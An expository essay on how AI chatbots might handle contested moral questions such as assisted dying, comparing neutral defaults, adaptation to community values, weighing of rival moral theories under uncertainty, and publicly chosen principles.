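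The man with motor neurone disease wants to choose before he loses his speech. A list of five perspectives may not help him much, because he has probably heard them all. Friends and doctors sometimes help people in his position by telling them what they would do themselves.

A system can do more than list the positions and still give no verdict. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 text, someone asks whether to leave a partner. The model should answer that only the user can decide, and ask when things started to change. Telling the user to leave counts as a violation. The October 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, goes further and lets the model raise consequences that the user may have overlooked or might later regret, but the model must not treat its prediction of what the user will choose as the user's decision. With the father, a model could ask what he fears most, explain which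 of those fears palliative care might relieve, and point out that he may lose the ability to take a drug himself before he qualifies for one. The choice of questions can still favor one side, since asking first about pain leads to a different conversation than asking first about his grandchildren.

Some users will want an opinion anyway. OpenAI lets users override the default against taking a stance, so the father could ask for the answer a Catholic priest or a Dutch doctor would give him. He chooses the perspective, and the system's task is to represent it faithfully.

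Taking no side is hardest with the request for the letter to the clinic, because the system can describe two positions but must either write the letter or not. Wu and Bodhwani accept that merging people's preferences into a single response can be useful when a system has to choose an action, but doing so gives up on representing the disagreement. If the system refuses to write the letter to stay neutral, the family gets the result that opponents of assisted dying would want. If it writes the letter, supporters may see ordinary secretarial work, but opponents may see the kind of complicity that the French conscience clause lets doctors and nurses avoid. A developer who wants the model to take no side therefore still needs another rule for deciding what it will do.

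## The view that AI should answer by the values of the user's community

An AI could decide whether to write the letter to the clinic by doing what people where the family lives would think right. It could use the same rule to give a moral verdict, so Belgians would get an answer based on Belgian values and Italians one based on Italian values. Those values may differ from the law.

### The case for adapting

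If a chatbot gives everyone the same verdict, and most of its training data and raters are American, a user in Jakarta gets American moral judgments that they had no say in. Supporters of adaptation regard this as an imposition, even if nobody intended it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that human-centred aims "resist universal solutions" because the best course depends on whom developers ask and how they define harm and benefit. On assisted dying, for example, someone who thinks the main harm is the death will want a chatbot to refuse different requests from someone who thinks it is the patient's suffering.

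OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that most countries cannot build a leading model of their own, so they need to adapt the best existing systems. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system, but few governments could afford to build their own.

A system that takes no side also avoids imposing a verdict, but a believer who asks whether an act is permitted may want an answer from within their own tradition rather than a list of positions.

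### Following a perspective or matching a population

Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user or operator specifies. The father, for example, might ask how a Dutch doctor would answer, and a faithful answer would include the parts he may not want to hear.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as:

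P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and g is the stated group. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is the share of people in the group who give it. If 60% of adults in a country say that a doctor may help a dying patient die, the model should give that answer about 60% of the time.

Giving each answer as often as the community holds it makes sense for a model that predicts survey results, but it is an odd way to advise a family. They ask once, so chance decides whether they read "permitted" or "forbidden". If the system handled the letter in the same way, it would write it for six families in ten and refuse the other four, even if their circumstances were identical. It could report the 60% figure instead, but that would describe opinion without giving the family a verdict. Steerable pluralism avoids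 this randomness, but someone has to choose the perspective.

### Whose judgements count

Wu and Bodhwani mainly argue that calling a model "pluralistic" means little unless the developer states both the objective and whose judgements define success. Those judgements can come from a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group within it. A model that matches world opinion overall may still not match opinion in any single country.

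Their example of two equal groups, one favouring an option at 80% and the other at 20%, shows how large the failure can be. Suppose the groups are two jurisdictions, the option is that a doctor may help a dying patient to die, and the model reverses the two rates. The total variation distance measures the gap between two sets of percentages:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The measure is 0 when the two sets of answers are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In the first jurisdiction, the model's rate for "permitted" is too low by 0.6 and its rate for "forbidden" is too high by 0.6. The measure is half the sum of these gaps, or 0.6.

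| Population | People answering "permitted" | Model answering "permitted" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jurisdiction | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second jurisdiction | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A developer who checked only the bottom row would report a perfect match, even though the system usually gives people the opposite of their neighbours' view.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both an objective and a human reference, some of which tested more than one combination. Seven tested steerable pluralism by country or region and ten tested distributional pluralism that way, but none tested Overton pluralism by country. To fill this gap, Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking well-sampled groups the same contested question, collecting the positions people hold, and recording which ones each group considers defensible. A position would not count merely because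 outsiders associate it with a country. Such a test could show, for example, whether people in England consider the Dutch practice on dementia reasonable or extreme.

### Naming the country, training on surveys and combining models

The simplest way to make a model answer by the values of the user's community is to name the user's country in the prompt. An operator can add a line saying that the user lives in Belgium, without retraining the model. However, the model may then answer based on an exaggerated idea of Belgians.

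Wu and Bodhwani test whether naming a country makes a model's answers more accurate by comparing their distance from real opinion with and without the country named. Suppose 55% of a country's people answer "permitted", while the model gives that answer 50% of the time with no country named and 90% of the time with the country named. Naming the country changed the model's answers but made them less accurate, increasing the distance from 5 to 35 percentage points. A good test also includes questions on which countries barely differ, because any large differences in the model's answers to those questions would be false.

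A second method is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. This preserves a 55–45 split, which training on only the most popular answer would lose. But the model can learn only from what the survey asked. If a questionnaire asks whether euthanasia is ever justified, the answers don't show what people think about honoring written requests from patients who later develop dementia. Training also cannot correct for a sample that left out part of the country. Researchers therefore need to test the model on new questions and new groups as well as those it trained on.

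Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, propose a third method, which leaves the main model unchanged and adds several small ones. Each small model trains on text from one community and comments on the user's question. The main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- for Overton pluralism, it summarises all of them;
- for steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from that;
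- for distributional pluralism, it works out the probability of each answer separately after reading each comment, and the system averages the results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

Suppose a country is 70% secular and 30% religious, and the main model gives "permitted" a probability of 80% after the secular comment and 20% after the religious one. Weighting by population gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, while equal weights give 50%. If the developer then replaced the religious model with a Catholic one and a Protestant one that each led to 20%, equal weights would give 40%, although nobody's views had changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this effect. Population weights avoid it only if each person is counted in exactly one community.

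The main attraction is that a developer can add a neglected community without retraining the whole system. Feng and colleagues began with six small models trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, mostly American. They compared the system's answers with national surveys, using a distance measure similar to the one above. The distance fell by 14.9% on average, by 25.8% for the United States and by 9.3% for Nigeria. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, however, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a model trained on African cultural norms then reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, and adding one trained on Asian cultural norms reduced it for Japan and India by 5.2%.

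These gains are modest, and the main models are now old. A continent is also a very crude stand-in for a community. A single European model would have to cover both Belgium and Italy, whose doctors differ sharply on euthanasia.

The method may suit assisted dying less well than party politics. *VITAL* (2025), a set of tests on health questions, found that simply asking a model for diverse views covered the range of views better than Modular Pluralism, whose small models left out part of that range in their comments. Relevant views that do appear in the comments may still not reach the user, since only about half the comments in Feng and colleagues' own tests appeared in the final answer. Fu and colleagues also object that running several models for every answer adds complexity and delay. Feng and colleagues reply that a few small models add little to the cost of a very large one.

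### Chatbots built for particular countries

Apertus, a Swiss model developed by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, is one of the best-documented attempts to build national values into a model. Its developers released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, explains that they trained it separately on controversial topics because standard rating data leave out the values of particular populations. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter with eleven articles, drawing on traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. They relied on a Chinese company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to interpret the charter and score possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it. Training then favoured the answers with high scores.

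The developers also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of the responses were favourable. This is good evidence that the charter is acceptable in Switzerland, but it only weakly suggests that the charter is distinctively Swiss, because most of the articles cover things like accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm, which Belgians might support just as strongly. The residents ranked the article on verified facts and sound reasoning first and the one on collective decision-making, which is closer to Swiss political tradition, relatively low.

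The charter does not settle the family's question either. It calls for both respect for autonomy and a presumption against irreversible actions. A model could cite the first as a reason to write to the clinic and the second as a reason to refuse.

OpenAI adapts one global model to different countries. When it launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, it promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) listed how far the company would customise ChatGPT among the big open questions. OpenAI partly answered this in February 2026, saying that a local version of ChatGPT may differ in language and tone, but not in "the substance or balance of facts presented". No version may help with persecution or mass surveillance, and if the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must tell the user what kind of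 information is missing and why.

The first pilot is for students in Estonia and follows the local curriculum. Under these rules, an Estonian ChatGPT could explain Estonian law and use Estonian examples, but it probably could not leave out facts that support an unpopular side of the debate on assisted dying. OpenAI also says that local relevance includes "reflecting cultural norms and values", which is hard to achieve through tone alone. The programme is still growing, but not every new partnership focuses on adapting ChatGPT to local culture. The one OpenAI announced with Chile in November 2026 concerns the use of AI in public administration, civil servants' skills and support for start-ups.

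A project in the United Arab Emirates may go further. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was fine-tuning a version for the Emirati government to suit the local dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped this version would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would still get the global version, with a notice whenever local law blocked something. The monarchy's political line may differ from what residents value, and residents may not feel free to tell a pollster if it does.

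HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN Chat in August 2025. HUMAIN (2025) claims "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance" and credits more than 600 experts and 250 evaluators with refining the model. Its launch announcement sets no limits on adaptation comparable to OpenAI's limits. HUMAIN says the product is intended for more than 400 million Arabic speakers and two billion Muslims, who are unlikely to all share one answer to a contested question.

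Some national chatbots have little to do with morals. In July 2026, South Korea invited bids for a free chatbot for all 52 million citizens and required at least half of the models to be domestic (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). The rule concerns who builds the models, though a Korean model might reflect Korean attitudes more closely.

### Divided countries and crude labels

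One objection is that countries do not have a single set of values. The House of Commons rejected assisted dying by only 16 votes, so a chatbot that gave "the English view" would contradict a large share of people in England. Supporters can reply that distributional pluralism preserves such divisions, and that developers can base answers on the values of smaller groups, such as people of one religion or age.

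Surveys measure smaller groups less accurately. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a result near 50% is usually accurate to within about 3 percentage points. If 30 of them are Catholics over seventy, the margin for that group is about 18 points. An apparent difference between elderly Catholics and everyone else might be due to chance, in which case a model trained on it would learn a stereotype.

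People also belong to several communities. A Dutch Catholic living in London belongs to three, which may disagree about assisted dying, and a system that goes by location will use the English one's values. Letting her choose the perspective solves this if she wants to know what a priest would say. It works less well for the letter, because anyone the system refused could ask again as a member of a more permissive community.

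To reduce stereotyping, Wu and Bodhwani propose relying less on labels and more on judgements that members of the group have made. Those judgements can show where groups agree, while a label encourages the model to look for a difference. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that a badly chosen set of community models could reinforce stereotypes. But collecting enough judgements from every community would be expensive, and the communities that current models represent worst may also be the hardest to survey.

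### Protecting minorities from the majority

A model's answers can closely match public opinion overall and still leave out a minority's view. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three different answers, while the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.1. If the third answer were a complete ban on assisted dying, the model would never express a view that one person in ten holds. Steering the model towards the majority's view would be worse for minorities, because it would leave out the second answer as well.

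The developer could give minority views extra weight. Wu and Bodhwani consider this defensible for a tool that helps people deliberate, but the model's answers then no longer match the population's views, and the developer should say so. Feng and colleagues point out that hateful groups might also seek better representation, so giving every minority extra weight would be undesirable.

An AI could also follow the community's values only within limits set by human rights, such as OpenAI's rules against persecution. These limits would stop a chatbot from helping a majority hunt down dissidents, but they would give little support to either side on assisted dying, because human rights law lets a country permit or ban it.

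### When a closer match is worse

Even a perfect match between an AI's answers and a community's values shows only what people believe. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, demonstrate this problem using institutions instead of countries. They estimated how much weight an institution's past decisions gave to each fact about a case, did the same for language models, and compared the two sets of weights on a scale from −1 (opposite weights) to 1 (the same weights).

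Their first study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84, and those that weighed the facts more like the Court also predicted its decisions better. Telling a model how the Court had weighed the facts could raise its score substantially, by 0.91 in the case of GPT-5.4-nano, which had scored lowest.

The second study used old decisions on consumer credit in Germany. The lender had given sex and marital status as much weight as property, and considerable weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker. On average, the five models that Weller and Barkett tested relied on these characteristics less than the lender had, and they tended not to adopt its weighting even when given a description of it. Matching the lender more closely would have meant more discrimination, so a high score was desirable for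 the Court's decisions but not for the lender's. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only by judging the decisions themselves.

The same is true of opinion on assisted dying. A model that follows the majority would reverse its answer whenever support crossed 50%, much as one that follows the law would when a few legislators changed their votes. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate measuring a population's opinions from choosing what a system should do with them.

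Supporters of community values can argue that a country's people have a better claim than a foreign company to settle its moral questions, whether or not the majority is right. This argument about legitimacy supports following the law more than following opinion surveys. Members of parliament debated the safeguards before they rejected the English bill. A survey respondent may never have heard those arguments, and has not agreed to let their answer decide what a chatbot will do for a neighbour.

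## The view that AI should weigh the rival moral views or defer to a collective decision

A country's law on assisted dying can be mistaken, and so can majority opinion there. A developer who takes that possibility seriously could have the system weigh the rival moral views by how likely each is to be correct and how much would be at stake if it were. Alternatively, the developer could let people choose the system's principles through a procedure they consider fair, without trying to determine which view is correct.

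### Acting without knowing which moral view is correct

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or norm is correct, not about facts. A son may know his father's prognosis and wishes in detail and still be unsure whether it would be wrong to help him die. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask what a conscientious person should do in that position.

Their method needs two kinds of number. A credence, between 0 and 1, is how likely the person thinks a moral theory is to be correct. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. With C for the credence in a theory and W for the choiceworthiness it assigns, the expected choiceworthiness of option A is:

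E(A) = C₁ × W₁(A) + C₂ × W₂(A) + …

If the theories' scores share a scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest total.

Suppose a developer has to decide which of three laws on assisted dying a system should favour. The developer has a credence of 0.6 in a theory based on autonomy and 0.4 in one based on the sanctity of life.

| | Open access | Access with safeguards | Ban |
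|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory (credence 0.6) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Sanctity-of-life theory (credence 0.4) | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The same, with the second theory's scores doubled | −10 | −3.2 | 0 |
| After equalising the variances | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.34 |

The sum for open access is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. Safeguards have the highest sum, 0.8, although neither theory ranks them first. They are a hedge because they score only two points below open access if the autonomy theory is correct, and lose half as much if the other theory is.

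A simpler rule is to follow the favourite theory, the one with the highest credence, which here means open access. MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule ignores the stakes and depends on how people count theories. Suppose the developer realises that the autonomy theory has two versions that agree about assisted dying, each with a credence of 0.3. The sanctity-of-life theory is now the favourite, so the rule leads to the ban, even though the developer is still 60% confident that open access is best.

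The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two versions of a theory as one if the person is certain that the versions will never give different advice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that few people are so certain, so their credence would be spread over many slightly different theories. Someone with 2% credence in one theory and 1% in each of 98 versions of its rival would have to follow the first theory, even when all 98 versions opposed it.

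Other philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject this approach because they hold that what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on how likely people think each view is to be true. This may be a correct account of right and wrong, but a developer who doesn't know which view is true cannot act on it.

### Putting two theories on one scale

The result of 0.8 assumes that a point means the same in both theories. But the sanctity-of-life theory would rank and space the three laws in the same way if its scores were −40, −20 and 0, and with those scores the ban wins. Scaling up the theory's scores by more than a fifth is enough to change the result.

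Even similar moral theories are hard to put on a common scale. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Assuming that saving one more person is worth the same in both theories does not produce a single exchange rate between their points. MacAskill and colleagues show this with the example of a drug that gives each patient nine more years of life. The exchange rate nearly doubles if the patients have already lived for 64 years instead of 16.

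The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating all theories' best options as equally good and their worst options as equally bad. His rule would still favor safeguards in the example, but it can give enormous influence to a theory that classes every option as either "permitted" or "forbidden". MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism that caps value at that of saving ten billion lives, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Under Lockhart's rule, she could not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

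They propose variance voting instead, for theories that have no common scale. Variance measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. The method subtracts the theory's average from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The autonomy theory's scores become about 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39, and the other theory's become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Weighting these by the credences gives the last row of the table. Doubling a theory's scores also doubles its standard deviation, so the change of scale no longer affects the result.

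For theories that only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda count, the voting rule that pooled reward models approximate. In the example, open access wins the Borda count because a ranking does not show that safeguards are nearly as good under the autonomy theory.

A weakness of variance voting is that adding an option every theory ranks last can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a fourth law, under which doctors may end patients' lives without asking them. The autonomy theory scores it at −50 and the sanctity-of-life theory at −30, so both rank it last. The totals for the original three laws become 0.26, 0.57 and 0.73, and the ban wins. Most of the spread in the autonomy theory's scores now comes from the fourth law, so the differences between its scores for the other three count for less.

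MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept that results can depend on the available options, partly because nobody could score every conceivable one. This dependence is a bigger problem for a chatbot than for a legislature considering a bill, because a user who asks whether assisted dying is wrong does not supply a list of options. The system has to choose the options itself, and its choice can determine the verdict.

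### The moral parliament

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. In the example, the autonomy theory would have 60 of the 100 seats. A majority vote would leave the other 40 delegates powerless, so Bostrom had them all negotiate as if the outcome would be decided by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

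If the delegates make no deal, open access has a 60% chance and the ban 40%. For the autonomy delegates, that lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while safeguards are worth 8. For the others, it is worth 0.6 × (−20) = −12, while safeguards are worth −10. Both groups therefore prefer safeguards, and this can be established without comparing their two scales. If the autonomy delegates held more than 80 seats, however, they would do better by refusing the compromise.

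*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) turned ideas like these into working programs. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent separate rewards for utilitarianism, which counted all harm, and for a rule-based theory, which counted only harm the agent caused. They tested it on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes.

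"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" proposes a method called Nash voting, which resembles a parliament. Each moral theory has a program that votes on its behalf from a limited budget, and the agent takes the action with the most votes after weighting them by its credence in each theory. In one scenario, the agent could push a large man in front of a trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting it was the natural compromise, but under Nash voting the agent almost never chose it, because each program spent its whole budget on its first choice and the theory with the higher credence won. Compromises appeared when the programs trained without knowing which opponent they faced. With variance voting, another of the paper's methods, the agent chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

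Variance voting failed a different test, in which Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that was the worst option under both theories. The agent never pressed the button, but adding it often made the agent switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman connect such failures to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that no voting rule without an element of chance can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless it lets one voter decide everything.

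These experiments are old and very simple. The researchers entered the moral scores by hand, whereas a language model would have to estimate them from a family's message.

### Language models and moral hesitation

Researchers have begun to build normative uncertainty into language models' reasoning. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, has a model select its criteria for each situation. Its options for handling moral uncertainty include committing to one framework, comparing several without combining them, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome.

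These methods lead to different choices among the three laws. Committing to the more likely theory leads to open access, and maximising expected value leads to safeguards. Avoiding the worst outcome leads to the ban, because open access could score −20 and safeguards −10. A model that selects its own method can therefore in effect select the verdict.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that an agent weighing moral theories should consider how hard each is to apply in the circumstances, as well as how confident it is in each. Theories that judge actions by their consequences work badly when an agent has little time or computing power to predict those consequences. A chatbot that has read one message about a father's illness can more easily apply a rule against assisting suicide than predict how his death would affect the family, but that is not evidence that the rule is correct.

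Models may also express too little doubt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people and language models on dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models rarely did. A confident answer may hide how close the decision was. In the example of the three laws, safeguards win by only 0.8 points and a slightly different scale would have favoured a ban, but a system that reported only the winner would not show this.

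Weighing theories is most useful for the request to write to the clinic, where the system has to act. As a hedge, the system could explain the clinic's admission rules and suggest that the father talk to his doctor, but not write the letter. Weighing theories is less useful for the question "Would it be wrong?" MacAskill and colleagues distinguish an appropriate choice, which makes sense given someone's uncertainty, from one that is morally right. A hedge can be appropriate even if it is wrong according to every theory under consideration.

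### Whose credences count

MacAskill and colleagues write about a single person who is unsure which moral view is right. Disagreement between societies is different, since a Dutch doctor and an English bishop may hold opposing views and both be certain. MacAskill and colleagues do not try to settle how much credence people should give each view. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that these credences could come from the system's designer or from a survey of the people concerned.

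If the designer's credences count, the designer's moral views determine the result. With the scores in the table, the ban wins when the credence in the autonomy theory is below about 0.56, and open access wins when it is above about 0.83. Two developers using the same rule and scores would build systems that gave opposite answers if one had a credence of 0.5 and the other 0.9.

A survey would reduce the designer's influence, but the share of people who accept a theory is not the probability that it is correct. If 60% of a population are sure of the autonomy theory and 40% are sure of the other, nobody there is 60% confident in the autonomy theory. Disagreement among informed people is arguably a reason for each of them to be less confident, but it doesn't determine how much less. Someone would also have to choose which population to survey, and Belgians and Italians would probably give different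 figures.

Supporters of the method can reply that it at least makes the disagreement precise. If developers published their credences and scores, an Italian critic could identify the number she rejected and check whether changing it would alter the verdict, which users cannot do with an ordinary reward model. But the philosopher Iason Gabriel notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people who reason this way would still have to convince others whose credences are different but equally reasonable.

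### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory. He argues that every leading theory in Western philosophy has implications that seem clearly wrong in some cases, or leaves important matters open, and that even someone who found the true theory could not prove it to everyone else. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, so building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it.

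Gabriel's argument requires people to agree only on how a system they share should behave. An archbishop who considers assisted dying wrong in principle can keep his view and his reasons, and can still hold that a fair procedure cannot make it right.

One way to find fair principles is to look for those that people already share, such as human rights. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and he tentatively expects them to want human control and some protection for the worst-off. They would find it harder to choose principles for assisted dying, because any of them might turn out to be a patient who wants to die, a patient whose relatives are pressing him to, or a nurse who objects to taking part. They would have reason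 to want safeguards, but the thought experiment does not settle how strict those should be.

Gabriel's other route is social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue for it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Developers already combine people's judgements whenever they train a reward model, so the practical question is whether they choose the rule deliberately. Arrow's theorem means that no rule will be perfect, but developers can still choose which faults to accept.

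Gabriel distinguishes continuously adding up people's preferences from having them discuss and vote on principles. He sees more promise in voting, because people who have taken part in a decision have endorsed it, which gives it a legitimacy that a calculation lacks. But a principle chosen by vote can still be wrong, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

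### A constitution chosen by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to choose the principles used in Constitutional AI, which a company's staff would normally choose. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

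Huang and colleagues did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2)

A statement that 90% of both groups support scores 0.81. One with 95% support in the first group and 50% in the second scores only 0.475. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed strong support from both groups. This partly answers Caputo, who points out that the procedure is still a form of majority rule. But the formula does little for a minority whose members are scattered across both groups.

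The cut-off also removes the kind of question on which people divide. The constitution contains neither the statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights nor the one that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A statement about helping people arrange an assisted death would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

The finished constitution has 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlap with those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. Several principles bear on the letter to the clinic. One favours the answer that most respects human autonomy, which is a reason to write the letter. Others favour the most law-abiding answer and the one that most discourages self-harm, which may be reasons to refuse, although "law-abiding" does not specify whose law. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to trade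 off conflicting principles, so the principles the public chose do not determine its answer on assisted dying.

To test the constitution's effect, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's. The models did about equally well in tests of language understanding and mathematics, and raters found them similarly helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often.

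These results show that public principles need not make a model worse, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well the model follows those principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not tested how closely such models follow specific principles.

### The Habermas Machine

A single vote does not capture how people's views can change when they discuss a question. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built to help small groups look for a statement they can all support. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

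The participants, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions privately. A language model drafted several group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system then used a voting rule to pick the drafts with the broadest predicted support. The participants ranked these and criticized the winner in writing, and the system produced revised versions, which they ranked again.

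The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, each of 75 groups also had a human mediator, a participant rather than a professional, who received some training and was promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

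Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of people on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so an 80–20 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred moving to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, the score did not change.

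An analysis of the statements' wording suggests that the machine did not favour the majority, although a mediator that aims for agreement might be expected to. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants still moved towards the majority's position somewhat more often than towards the minority's.

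In a separate trial, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not move. Assisted dying was not among the questions, and opinion on it could follow either pattern. Views based on religious doctrine may be as fixed as views on Brexit, but discussion might change worries about safeguards.

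The machine does not check facts, and the trial left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. Both omissions matter here because the debate is partly about how well doctors can predict death. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic debate, which private messages to a machine do little to build. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that few studies have tested such tools. The trial's main gap for contested questions is that every participant lived in the same country. Nobody yet knows whether the machine could help Dutch and Hungarian citizens agree, or whether they would want one statement to cover both countries.

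### Who belongs to the electorate

Holding a vote requires choosing an electorate, and part of the disagreement over assisted dying is about which electorate should decide. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Gabriel raises it when he asks whether a vote on AI principles should represent individuals or states.

The same opinions can lead to different collective decisions, depending on how they are pooled and weighted. If the Belgian and Italian publics felt about euthanasia as the doctors surveyed by Mroz and colleagues did, 80.8% of Belgians and 37.9% of Italians would be in favour. Average support would be 59% if the two countries counted equally, but about 45% if each person counted equally, because Italy's population is much larger. Separate votes would permit euthanasia in Belgium and forbid it in Italy.

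Another vote cannot settle which method to use, because that vote would also need an electorate. The choice is not neutral either. Someone who thinks assisted dying violates the right to life will want a universal rule, as they would for murder, while someone who considers it a private decision may think that even a national majority should have no say.

Collective Constitutional AI shows how who votes can unintentionally influence a model's principles. Anthropic's constitution contained four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. Huang and colleagues offered their American voters a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but the final constitution has no principle on the subject. Leaving it out posed little risk to those voters and more to the model's users elsewhere, who had no vote.

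One reply is that the people affected by a decision should make it. When a chatbot answers a family in London, that seems to mean people in England, but the group is hard to limit. Disabled people may fear that easier access to assisted dying will put pressure on them, and the staff of the Swiss clinic will have to act on the letter. If everyone with a stake has a vote, the electorate soon extends beyond the country.

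A more practical reply is to use existing electorates. States have voters' lists, parliaments and courts, and most people accept their authority even when they lose. But this amounts to following local law, which already comes from a collective procedure, and it does not help people whose government does not hold free elections. Gabriel adds that advanced AI may be too global to divide neatly by country, and that some practices are oppressive even when most of a society supports them.

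Huang and colleagues suggest being explicit about which public a model represents, so that nobody mistakes its principles for universal ones. Developers could also run the same procedure separately in many countries. Any principle that passed in all of them, such as a requirement to be honest, would not depend on how developers defined the public. The results on assisted dying would probably differ, but the countries might still agree on how a shared system should handle the difference. Dutch supporters and Hungarian opponents could both accept that the system should tell users accurately what their own country's law allows, provided that it can.

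## Whether AI systems get local law right

Dutch supporters and Hungarian opponents of assisted dying might both accept a system that tells users what their own country's law allows, but only if it gets that law right. This is one of five factual questions on which the competing views depend:

- whether systems state the law of each place correctly;
- whether they give the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question;
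- whether their answers match what people in each country think;
- whether one country's restrictions on speech affect users elsewhere;
- whether anyone can forecast a system's verdict before asking for it.

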